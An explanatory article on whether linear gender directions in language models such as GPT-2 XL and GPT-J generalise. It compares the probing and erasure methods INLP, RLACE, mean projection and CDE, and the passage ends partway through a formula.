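# Whether linear gender directions in language models carry over to harder prompts and across probing methods

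## What a gender direction is, and how one is found, edited and tested

A gender direction is a single vector in a language model's internal activations that researchers propose as the representation of male versus female in a text. If they are right about a given model, moving the activations along that vector changes the pronouns the model produces but not the rest of the text. Researchers who study how models store concepts find gender a useful test case because English pronouns mark it plainly. Those who want to reduce gender bias in models hope the vector is something they can remove. Both groups usually find it using very short paired sentences, such as "She took" and "He took", and need further experiments to learn whether it has the same effect on other text.

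### From "She forgot" to "her"

After the prompt "She forgot", GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI, gives "her" a high probability and "his" a low one. Fabien Roger used this example in his work on the model, writing for SaferAI, an organization that aims to audit large language models.

The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, which in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. Then 48 layers process the vectors in turn. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of methods for finding such directions, describes the stream as a bottleneck, because information from the input can reach the output only if it is present at some position in every layer's stream. So if the model uses the gender of "She", there should be a trace of it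 at both layer 10 and layer 30.

The trace may be at a different position, though. Gender enters at "She", but the model predicts the next word from the position of "forgot", so attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between positions) have to carry it there. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* about prompts like "The nurse said that", which the smallest GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". Editing therefore requires choosing a position as well as a direction, and a good vector can look useless at the wrong token. Roger avoids this choice by editing every position.

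At the last position the model takes the dot product of its final vector, λ, with an "unembedding" vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score, and probabilities are proportional to exp(logit). It follows that

logit(her) − logit(his) = λ·(γ(her) − γ(his)) = log [P(her) / P(his)].

If the logit for "her" is 3 higher than the logit for "his", "her" is about twenty times as probable as "his". When the next word is a subject pronoun, researchers usually check whether an edit had an effect by measuring the difference between the logits for "she" and "he", called the he–she logit difference.

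Because this formula is linear, a direction that separates "her" from "his" exists by construction at the end of the model, as it would for any two tokens. It would be a real finding if one direction also separated "queen" from "king", or if such a direction existed in the middle of the network, where many layers still have to process the edited activations.

### The linear representation hypothesis

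The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from this to the claim that a model stores a concept along a direction, or in a small linear subspace, of its activations. One engineering reason to expect something like this is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it is stored linearly, but not if it is stored nonlinearly, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains.

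For gender the hypothesis bundles three claims that can come apart:

- Readout: a linear function of the activations tells text about women from text about men.
- Control: editing the activations along the direction changes the output in the expected way.
- Transfer: a direction found on one set of sentences still gives readout and control on sentences of another sort.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat readout and control as logically distinct claims, the first about the formation of a representation and the second about its use. They also argue that any such claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. The claim that models store every feature as a direction already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent on a circle. The claim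 that models store *some* features as directions is close to unfalsifiable, since any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". On this view, "GPT-2 has a gender direction" is not well defined, but an experiment can refute the claim that "at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, this vector controls the pronoun on sentences of this form".

The idea comes from word embeddings, tables that hold one vector per word, in which "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, projected occupations onto the she–he axis of an embedding trained on Google News. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. They proposed removing the axis from words that ought to be neutral while keeping it in words like "queen". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in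 *Lipstick on a Pig*, then showed for two debiasing methods that the distances between the neutralized words still reflected their gender associations. A later geometric study, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026), found direct bias concentrated in the leading component and associative bias spread over many dimensions. So even in embeddings, one axis held only part of what people mean by gender. Embeddings are also the simpler case, because "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. A language model computes new vectors for each text, so a direction found in some texts may not carry over to others.

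The best-known formal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs of output words, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen). Gender has an unembedding direction γ̄ if every difference γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man), … is a positive multiple of it. They prove that γ̄ then allows readout, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are proportional to λ·γ̄, where λ is the context vector, and the same γ̄ works for every pair. On the input side, they compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If all such pairs differ along one direction λ̄, it allows control, because adding a multiple of λ̄ to the context vector raises the probability of the female word and leaves independent concepts, such as French versus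 English, unchanged. The two directions generally differ, but under some further assumptions λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary.

In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues found that word pairs lined up with a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts, including gender. They then took the final vector for the prompt "Long live the" and added a gender direction λ̄, scaled by a factor α. The top word was "king" at α = 0 and "Queen" at α = 0.1. By α = 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

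The result is clean, but the setting is narrow. The theory and the edit both concern the last layer, so there were no later layers that could have left the change unused or undone it, whereas the experiments that Lee and colleagues collect mostly find the strongest effects in intermediate layers. The method also requires concepts that come as pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, remove this restriction by working from differences between activations. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random, untrained unembedding vectors show the same near-perpendicular concepts after the same rescaling. This makes it less surprising that gender steering leaves capitalization alone, though it does not weaken the evidence for the shift from "king" to "queen".

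### Recipes for a direction

Most methods for finding a gender direction start from contrastive pairs, inputs meant to differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Some pairs differ in more than gender. Chintam and colleagues set "The nurse said that" against "The man said that", which maximizes the change in the pronoun but also removes the occupation.

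Write h for an activation at the chosen layer, and μ_F and μ_M for the average activation over the female and male inputs. The simple recipes are these, each followed by scaling to length 1 where the edit calls for it:

| Recipe | Direction |
|---|---|
| Classifier direction | the weights w from fitting P(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) to labeled activations |
| Mean difference | Δμ = μ_F − μ_M |
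| First principal component | the unit vector d with the largest Σ((h − μ)·d)², where μ is the mean of all the activations |
| Unembedding difference | γ(she) − γ(he) |
| Gradient | the gradient with respect to h of logit(she) − logit(he) |

Methods for finding a gender direction use different information. The principal component is the direction of greatest variation, computed without labels, and it matches gender only if nothing else varies within the pairs. The unembedding difference is computed without any sentences. It belongs to the last layer, so using it at layer 20 assumes that the model already represents its next-word prediction in the same coordinates there. The gradient is the direction in which a small push most raises "she" over "he", but it gives little information about the effect of large pushes. More elaborate methods train the direction, either against a classifier (INLP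 and RLACE) or against the model's own output (CDE and DAS), and LEACE computes a removal in closed form. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans) weights the inputs by probabilities instead of using labeled data.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect classifier weights and a mean difference to agree. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every activation doubles the first entry of the mean difference, but the first entry of the classifier weights must halve to keep w·h the same. The angle between the two vectors therefore depends on the choice of units, and so does any conclusion that two methods "found the same direction".

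### Why an accurate classifier is weak evidence

A classifier that sorts female from male sentences with 99% accuracy establishes readout on those sentences. Its weight vector may still not be the model's gender direction, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose gender appears in two independent coordinates. In coordinate A, female and male sentences differ by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. In coordinate B, they differ by only 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier should rely on B, where the groups hardly overlap. Linear discriminant analysis divides each mean difference by the variance, so it gives A a weight of 10/100 = 0.1 and B a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The resulting classifier direction lies almost exactly along B and separates the groups almost perfectly, while the mean difference, (10, 1), points almost exactly along A.

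Deleting B doesn't change the output if the later layers compute the pronoun from A, and deleting the mean difference doesn't change it if they compute the pronoun from B. The classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the activations, not on how the model uses them.

Correlated concepts add a second problem. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. A classifier trained on it to detect gender could learn to detect French instead, and still score well if the test set contains no French text about women. Test sentences built from the same templates as the training sentences don't reveal this failure, which is one reason to use harder prompts even when testing readout. Testing control requires editing the activations and running the rest of the model.

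### Three edits

In the formulas below d has length 1, so h·d is the amount of the direction present in h.

Projection removes the component of h along d, replacing h with h − (h·d)d. If only d carries gender, the model can no longer distinguish "She forgot" from "He forgot", and the gap between the two prompts closes. But setting h·d to zero can itself disrupt the model. If h·d ranges from 8 on male sentences to 12 on female ones, the later layers never receive a value of zero in normal use. The mean-preserving variant, h − (h·d)d + md, instead sets h·d to its average m, which is 10 here. (Roger uses the median.) One can score a projection as 1 minus the ratio of the gap after the edit to the gap before it.

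A swap replaces the component along d with the one from the paired input and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. If h comes from "She forgot" and h′ from "He forgot", h becomes h + ((h′ − h)·d)d. A successful swap reverses the model's preference, for example from log-odds of +3 for "her" over "his" to −3. Arora and colleagues measure this as a log odds-ratio, which is how far the log-odds shift toward the other answer. It is 6 in this example and would be 0 if the edit did nothing.

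On Fabien Roger's definition, a direction d encodes gender if the activation after a layer splits into a part along d that depends only on gender and a perpendicular part that depends on everything else. Two paired prompts then have equal perpendicular parts, so swapping their parts along d must turn one output into the other. Passing this swap test does not prove that a direction encodes only gender. A direction that carries gender and other things would pass just as well, and swapping the entire activation at every position would pass perfectly, though we would learn nothing from it. As a control, Roger applies the same vector to prompts about politics and simple facts, where a gender direction should have no effect.

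Steering changes h to h + αd, where the experimenter chooses α. It needs no paired input, which makes it the practical edit for open-ended text, but a large enough push along many directions will change some output. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to d, but not that the model used d to track gender before the edit. Steering also depends on the length of d, whereas projection and swap depend only on the line d lies on. If d is an unscaled mean difference, doubling its length doubles the steering for the same α.

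### What makes a prompt harder

Suppose the direction comes from sentences like "She took" and "He took", where the next word is "her" or "his". The mildest change to the prompt is new wording, as in "She forgot".

An indirect cue is a bigger step. Roger's prompt "Arden loves to dance, but" gives the model only an uncommon name and a stereotyped activity to infer gender from, and replacing "dance" with "fight" is supposed to change the model's prediction from "she" to "he". "The nurse said that" works the same way through a profession. Guessed gender may be a different feature from stated gender. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the literature, where one "gender" result concerns turning "king" into "queen" and another concerns sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question, and". If a vector found from stated gender also controls guessed gender, the model has merged the two.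 Failure might mean only that the model represents them separately.

A test can state gender plainly in the prompt but measure its effect indirectly, for example by comparing "pink" with "blue" after "Her favorite color is". This guards against trivial success, where the vector only makes "her" more likely and "his" less likely, since neither word is an answer here. But the test is less precise, because the model's preference for "pink" may be weak to begin with, and a score computed as a fraction of a small gap is noisy.

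Testing in another language removes the English tokens. In French, the possessives "son" and "sa" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a French test has to use "il" and "elle" or another word that depends on the person's gender.

In principle, all of this also holds for longer prompts, but they have more text between the cue and the pronoun, with more positions where the model may have stored the gender. There is some evidence that the form of the prompt affects where researchers find gender information. Chintam and colleagues located the attention heads responsible for biased pronouns mostly in the final layers of GPT-2 small, while earlier work on the same family of models had pointed to the middle layers. They suspect that the datasets explain the difference, because theirs used sentences like "The nurse said that", while the earlier study mainly used sentences in which the model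 must work out whom a pronoun refers to.

A distractor is material that should not affect the answer. Arora and colleagues include distractors in their grammar tasks, as in "The author near the senators", where the verb must agree with "author", not "senators". The equivalent for gender is a second person, as in "She waved to her brother, and he waved back, but she forgot", where the right continuation is still "her". But a direction for whether *the text* is about a woman or a man no longer has a clear meaning here, because the text is about both, and the model has to keep track of which gender belongs to whom.

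## Removing gender from GPT-2: a trained classifier against an adversarial projection

In late 2022 Fabien Roger tried to remove gender from GPT-2 XL by deleting a single direction from its residual stream. Deleting the weight vector of an accurate gender classifier barely changed the text the model wrote, but deleting a direction trained adversarially with RLACE changed it much more. He couldn't explain the difference at first, and a mistake in his first analysis made it look stranger than it was.

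If a direction has hardly any effect on the sentences it came from, its failure on harder prompts is weak evidence about how the model stores gender.

### INLP and RLACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They wanted to edit a set of vectors so that no linear classifier could predict gender from them better than by always guessing the more common class. The procedure is:

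1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and call its weights w₁.
2. Project w₁ out of every vector h. Now h·w₁ is zero for every input, so this classifier has nothing left to work with. (The vectors with h·w₁ = 0 make up the "nullspace" of w₁.)
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, delete its weights w₂ in the same way, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

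One round is rarely enough, because other directions still partly predict gender. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word embeddings, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender in these embeddings spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. A small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, still recovered gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

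A partly overlapping team then found that one direction was enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix in advance the number of dimensions k that they will delete, and treat the deletion as a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y, θ·Ph).

Here y is the gender label and P deletes k dimensions from h. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the prediction loss and P to raise it. RLACE, the algorithm for classification, alternates between a gradient step on the classifier with P fixed and a gradient step on P with the classifier fixed. After the step on P, P is usually no longer a projection, so RLACE replaces it with the nearest symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. These matrices form a slightly larger set than the projections and are easier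 to optimize over. In practice, the result is close to a true projection.

INLP deletes whatever the best classifier used. RLACE looks for the deletion that leaves the best *remaining* classifier as bad as possible, and these can be different directions. Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on short biographies, using vectors from BERT, an older language model from Google:

| Deletion | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
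|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| RLACE, 1 dimension | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.21% | 71.94% |

Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.52% accuracy. So removing one dimension with RLACE erased gender about as well as removing about a hundred with INLP, and it preserved much more of the information about professions. The erasure was again only linear, and on GloVe, nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after RLACE.

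Later papers still compare against both methods. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives RLACE's objective as a special case of a broader one, and *LEACE* (2023) replaces iterative training with a closed-form edit.

Roger used each method to delete exactly one dimension, so the comparison is fair in that sense. For INLP this meant stopping after the first round, which he acknowledged is not how its inventors meant it to be used. His "INLP" results are therefore for a single classifier direction.

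### What the two edits did to GPT-2

Roger collected activations between layers 23 and 24, halfway through the model, from simple sentences about men and women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with about 95% accuracy. After he deleted the classifier's direction, a newly trained classifier still reached about 90%. When he instead deleted the direction found by RLACE, the adversarial method, accuracy fell to about 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees).

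He then applied the same edits while the model was running, setting the component along the direction to its median. He measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she", scaled by the larger of the two, on the sentences he had trained on. A score of 1 means the pronoun that fits the sentence is much more likely than the other, 0 means the two are equally likely, and a negative score means the wrong pronoun is more likely. The unedited model scored 0.87.

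| Edit | Classifier direction | RLACE direction |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to the median | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reversal | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Doubling | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Projecting out the RLACE direction had the larger effect, but neither effect was large. Even without that direction, the model kept more than four fifths of its original preference, which is odd because a linear classifier was now at chance. Roger edited every token position, so the later layers could only have gotten the gender from the edited residual stream. Some gender information must have survived there in a form that the classifier missed. It may have been nonlinear or along other directions at some token positions.

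For the second row, Roger reversed the component along the direction instead of removing it, replacing h with h − 2(h·d)d, as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had suggested. Roger called this swapping. Unlike the swap defined earlier, it needs no paired sentence, though the two edits give similar results if the male and female values are equal in size and opposite in sign. Reversing the component along the RLACE direction made the model prefer the wrong pronoun on average, while doing so along the classifier direction only weakened its preference for the right one.

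Roger also had each version of the model continue a few prompts with the same random seeds, so the continuations stay identical until an edit changes a sampled word. After a prompt in which the speaker insults someone called Ezra, the unedited model referred to Ezra as "he" in all three continuations. By Roger's count, this fell to two with the RLACE projection and none with the reversal. Deleting the classifier direction left two of the three continuations unchanged, and the third differed only near the end.

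Nanda had worried that an edit like this might simply damage the model. It is easy to break a network by changing its internal activations, and he guessed that for any ten unrelated prompts one could train a direction that disrupts all of them without representing any concept. Roger agreed that breaking the model was "one of the big things" the technique does, and his samples support this. On a prompt about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns, where gender should not matter, the RLACE projection changed all three continuations, while deleting the classifier direction changed only one. The model edited for gender also produced strange results on political prompts. Doubling the RLACE component should have strengthened the preference for the right pronoun, but the preference fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83. Roger thought the edit had probably broken too much else.

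The RLACE direction does seem to carry gender, along with other things that the model relies on. The best evidence that it carries gender is the score of −0.29. Random damage should move the score toward zero but not well past it, because such damage would not systematically favor the wrong pronoun.

Roger checked two other explanations. Nanda pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the activations, and that the model might have learned to store things redundantly as a result. Roger repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, a much smaller model that he believed was trained without dropout, and got qualitatively similar results. In that model, the activations along the RLACE direction were extremely large, and deleting the direction harmed the model on every subject. He also replaced gender with the political left and right in GPT-2 and found the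 same contrast between the two methods. These checks make it unlikely that the contrast comes from dropout or from something peculiar to gender, but they cover only two concepts and two old models.

### Why the best classifier gives the wrong direction to delete

To understand the difference, Roger plotted the activations along each direction, but he accidentally swapped the plots' titles. The classifier therefore seemed to have found the direction in which men's and women's sentences differed most, and RLACE a direction with a small but clean difference. This led him to ask why a network would not use the directions along which its activations vary the most. Correcting the titles removed the reason for that question, because the classifier direction had the small but clean difference and the RLACE direction had the large one.

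A second invented example, again with one large difference and one low-noise difference, shows why this matters for deletion. Suppose the female and male activations form two Gaussian clouds whose averages differ by Δμ = (4, 1). Within each cloud, the two coordinates are independent, with variance 4 in the first and 1/16 in the second.

As before, the best classifier divides each difference by its variance. With Σ for the covariance matrix within each class, its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, which here gives

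w = (4 / 4, 1 / (1/16)) = (1, 16).

The two averages are √(4²/4 + 1²·16) = √20 ≈ 4.47 standard deviations apart along w. A threshold halfway between them is 2.24 standard deviations from each, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

In two dimensions, deleting w leaves only the perpendicular direction (16, −1). Along it, the averages differ by 16·4 − 1·1 = 63, and the standard deviation is √(16²·4 + 1/16) ≈ 32. The averages are still almost two standard deviations apart, so a new classifier is right about 84% of the time.

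Deleting Δμ instead leaves only the direction (1, −4), along which the averages differ by 1·4 − 4·1 = 0. Both clouds have the same shape, so they now coincide, and no classifier of any kind can do better than 50%.

| Direction | Accuracy when used to classify | Best accuracy after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, (1, 16) | 98.7% | 84% |
| Mean difference, (4, 1) | 86% | 50% |

The mean difference classifies gender less accurately than the trained classifier, but deleting it removes gender more effectively. An ideal run of RLACE would also find this direction here, because after deleting any other, the best remaining classifier still performs above chance.

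Deleting a unit vector d leaves a gap of Δμ − (Δμ·d)d between the class averages, which is zero only if d is parallel to Δμ. The weights Σ⁻¹Δμ are parallel to Δμ only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, part of the gap remains, and a new linear classifier can use it.

The size of that gap may also explain why GPT-2's text barely changed. In the example, deleting w shortens the distance between the averages from 4.12 to 3.93, or 95% of the original. Roger did not compare the RLACE direction with the mean difference in GPT-2. If the two were close, the cosine similarity of 0.6 between the RLACE and classifier directions implies that deleting the classifier direction left √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the distance between the average activations for men and women. The later layers would then have received most of the original difference.

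Some theory supports the assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues prove in the RLACE paper that if the classifier minimizes squared error, the best single direction to delete is Xᵀy, where X holds the centered activations and y the labels. With equal numbers of male and female sentences and labels of +1 and −1, Xᵀy is a multiple of the mean difference, Δμ. In this case, the first round of INLP differs only by an extra inverse. It deletes the best regressor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which for two classes points the same way as Σ⁻¹Δμ. For the logistic loss that RLACE uses in classification, they have no such formula and rely on experiments, in which one direction was enough.

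### Deleting the mean difference directly

If the mean difference is the right thing to delete, an adversarial game is unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed deleting the mean difference directly, a method they call mean projection. Roger later added a note to his write-up saying that their account satisfactorily explained what he had seen.

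They attribute INLP's failure to the support vector machine that its inventors mainly used as the classifier. It uses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, only the points on the outer edge of each class affect where it goes. Two datasets with the same outlines therefore give the same classifier direction, even if the points inside are distributed very differently. Removing that direction might mix the classes well in one dataset but leave most points easy to separate in the other. The difference between the class means, by contrast, depends on all the points.

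On GloVe vectors for male- and female-associated words, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. In the RLACE paper's GloVe experiment, INLP had not reached that level after 20 rounds, so the count depends on the set-up. Mean projection also disturbed the rest of the space less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbors of 40 randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43.

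After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgments better than before. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 after mean projection. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along *random* directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's improvement therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions and had nothing to do with gender. If researchers delete many dimensions from a language model, a change in its output may not be due to removing the target concept.

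A few extreme points can pull a class's mean away from where most of the class lies, and the classes may then remain easy to separate after mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a variant based on the Tukey median, a version of the ordinary median for many dimensions, and prove that it does nearly as well as any single projection can in the worst case. It is too slow to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice. Neither method removes nonlinear information, and a small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection.

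### Borderline sentences and redundant features

Some readers of Roger's results blamed the classifier. One argued that if one boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and a few outliers or borderline cases determine which one training picks. On this view, the classifier direction mostly reflects those few sentences, so nobody should expect it to be the model's concept of gender.

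Roger replied that the classifier labeled nearly all the sentences correctly, so it had learned about more than outliers. He accepted the broader point that the classifier measures a correlation between activations and labels, not how the model uses the activations. He did not claim to have found "the concept of gender" with RLACE either. Another reader proposed trying a support vector machine, but Roger doubted it would matter, because the two groups overlapped slightly in his data, leaving no true margin to maximize, and changing the classifier's regularization had made no difference.

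The two-dimensional example supports him. It contains no outliers or mislabeled points, and the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ depend on every point in both clouds, yet deleting the direction they define still leaves 84%. Borderline cases can make a classifier direction worse, but even without them it would be the wrong direction to delete.

Nanda's main hypothesis was that a model might represent several correlated features, such as being a woman, wearing a dress and having long hair. Deleting the first would then change little, because the model could infer the pronoun from the others. Another reader added that gender has unusually many connotations and suggested a narrower distinction, such as British against American spelling. Roger thought something like this was certainly happening, though his training sentences were too basic to involve most of the correlated features.

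Redundancy is consistent with the modest effect of both projections (0.82 and 0.73, compared with 0.87 without projection). The geometry explains why one direction did better than another of the same dimension, which redundancy does not. The two explanations can both be true, and Roger's experiment can't be used to measure how much each contributes.

Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, said in the discussion that the result had surprised his team too. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. The proof works for some objectives, such as removing as much explained variance or correlation as possible, where the best direction to delete is the one that captures the most. But INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification. Ravfogel also noted that INLP has to remove many dimensions even when tested on its own training data. This rules out overfitting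 as the explanation, because if a classifier had merely memorized quirks of the training set, deleting its direction would at least make it hard to find another that works on that set.

### When gender is correlated with something else

Ravfogel mentioned a separate criticism that applies to both of his methods. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that when the concept one wants to delete is correlated with a feature one wants to keep, a classifier may use that feature even if doing so doesn't make it more accurate.

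Suppose that a vector has one coordinate for gender and another for profession, and that the gender coordinate alone separates the men from the women perfectly. A clean classifier would use only that coordinate. Its margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest cases. If profession predicts gender for just those cases, tilting the classifier slightly toward profession moves them further from the boundary and widens the margin, so a classifier trained for the widest margin will always tilt. Logistic regression approaches the same classifier if it trains for long enough on separable data.

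Deleting the tilted direction removes some information about profession and leaves some information about gender mixed with what remains. Later rounds of INLP can't undo the mixing. Each round also shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds they may hold nothing useful.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct deletion should have left them unaffected. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and INLP had to remove the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever negation words were correlated with contradiction in the data, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the concept was sentence length, a classifier that had not used length became sensitive to it partway through the deletion.

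A model's performance can drop when researchers delete a concept from its activations, even if the model was not using that concept. Kumar and colleagues found this in classifiers, which undermines the common inference that such a drop shows the model was using the concept. The small fall from 0.87 to 0.73 in Roger's experiment is open to the same doubt. The reversal to −0.29 is harder to explain that way, because it changes the output in a predicted direction.

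Kumar and colleagues also prove that adversarial removal can fail, but their setting differs from RLACE because it trains the main classifier and the adversary together. They conjecture that every method based on such classifiers has similar problems. Ravfogel accepted that their constructions exist, but said that the methods are effective in practice and that he saw no direct connection to Roger's puzzle. He seems right about the puzzle, because the gap between the classifier direction and the mean difference appears in the two-dimensional example, which has no second concept.

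Switching to the mean difference would not solve the correlation problem. If the female sentences mention nurses more often than the male ones do, the difference between their averages includes some of the difference between nurses and other people. The data has to change, and Kumar and colleagues recommend pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. The simplest are contrastive pairs such as "She took" and "He took". These never mention a profession, which keeps profession out of the direction, but they also give no information about how the model handles gender when a profession is present. Roger's scores don't provide that information either, because he measured them on his training sentences. He later tested a direction on prompts less similar to the training data in GPT-J, a larger model.

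## From "She took" to harder sentences in GPT-J

In *Extracting and Evaluating Causal Direction in LLMs’ Activations* (December 14, 2022), Fabien Roger tested whether gender directions carry over to harder prompts. He found directions in GPT-J using sentences like "She took" and tried them on harder English sentences and on French. Most failed, but the RLACE direction carried over, and a direction he trained on the model's own output did slightly better. He later found that the trained direction did much worse on ordinary web text, while methods based on the mean difference still worked reasonably well.

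### Five training patterns and eleven test patterns

GPT-J-6B is an open model with about 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and its activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. Roger ran the experiment separately at five layers, and every method had to produce a single direction at each one.

He wrote five training patterns, each of which could be filled in many ways, and eleven test patterns of varying difficulty. The training sentences had the form "She took" and "He took", where the next word should be "her" or "his". The easiest test sentences had the same form but different words.

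One harder pattern paired "Her favorite color is" with "His favorite color is" and compared "pink" with "blue" as answers, so the cue was still a pronoun but the answer wasn't. Another paired "Arden loves to dance, but" with "Arden loves to fight, but" and compared "she" with "he". These prompts contain no pronouns, so a direction that only marks the words "She" and "He" should fail. In the French sentences, both the cue and the answer were in a language that none of the methods had seen in training.

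The classifiers received the activation at each position as a separate training example, so one boundary had to work for pronouns, verbs and any other words in a pattern. A classifier may learn nothing from some positions. In "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", the activations at "but" are identical, because GPT-J processes text from left to right and no gendered word has come yet. In a mean difference, these two activations cancel, which shortens the vector without changing its direction.

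### Scoring a swap and a projection

Roger's main test was the swap. If the component along d comes from the sentence with "Her", that sentence is the relevant input and the one with "His" is the irrelevant input. The success rate for a word such as "pink" is

success = (mixed − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the model's score for "pink" in that condition. Suppose the probability of "pink" is 0.030 on the relevant input, 0.010 on the irrelevant one and 0.025 after the swap. Then the success rate is (0.025 − 0.010) / (0.030 − 0.010) = 0.75.

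In practice, Roger used log-probabilities, which give log(0.025/0.010) / log(0.030/0.010) ≈ 0.83 for the same numbers. The choice matters more when the probabilities are far apart. If the swap raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the target is 0.01, the success rate is 0.5 with log-probabilities but only 0.09 with raw ones.

He also clipped every success rate to between 0 and 1, so a swap that overshoots the target scores the same as one that hits it exactly, and a swap that pushes the wrong way scores the same as one that does nothing. This makes small average scores hard to interpret. If an edit has no real effect on gender but randomly shifts the answer by +0.3 or −0.3, the clipped scores are 0.3 and 0, and their average is 0.15.

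For projection, the score was the fraction of the gap between the two inputs that the edit closed. If "her" has a log-probability 3 higher after "She took" than after "He took", and the projection reduces this difference to 0.6, the score is 0.8. A projection can score high by accident, because an edit that damaged GPT-J so badly that it gave the same output for every prompt would score 1. Damage alone is much less likely to produce a successful swap, because a swap requires a particular output.

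Roger described three limits of the swap test. The test works only for concepts where one can write pairs of sentences that differ in nothing else. When a pair also differs in some other way, the rest of the activation comes from the wrong sentence, and even a perfect gender direction can score below 1, so the score is only a lower bound. The Arden sentences may have this problem, because a sentence about dancing and one about fighting could continue differently for reasons unrelated to gender.

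The test also does not penalize a direction for carrying information beyond gender, so Roger added controls on other subjects. This problem gets worse with several directions at once.

His third limit is that success on one set of sentences doesn't guarantee success on others. The model may compute something else that happens to give the right answers on those sentences, and a method that uses training data may overfit to them. He therefore included tests far from the training sentences. For complex concepts, he also checked that a direction worked only in the middle layers. Before the first layer, "She" and "He" are two token vectors, and swapping along the difference between them replaces one word with the other. After the last layer, a swap can exchange the scores of "her" and "his" without involving any broader concept.

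### Training a direction to pass the test

Every step of the swap is differentiable, so one can train d to make it succeed. Roger called his version of this Causal Direction Extraction, or CDE:

1. Run both sentences of a pair and save their activations at the chosen layer.
2. Build the mixed activation, with the component along d from sentence A and the rest from sentence B.
3. Run the remaining layers on it and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the ones for A.
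4. Adjust d by gradient descent to bring the two closer, keeping its length at 1.

He measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)), where the sum is over all tokens y. If N(A) is the model's output for A, and N_d(A, B) is its output after the swap, CDE looks for the d of length 1 that minimizes

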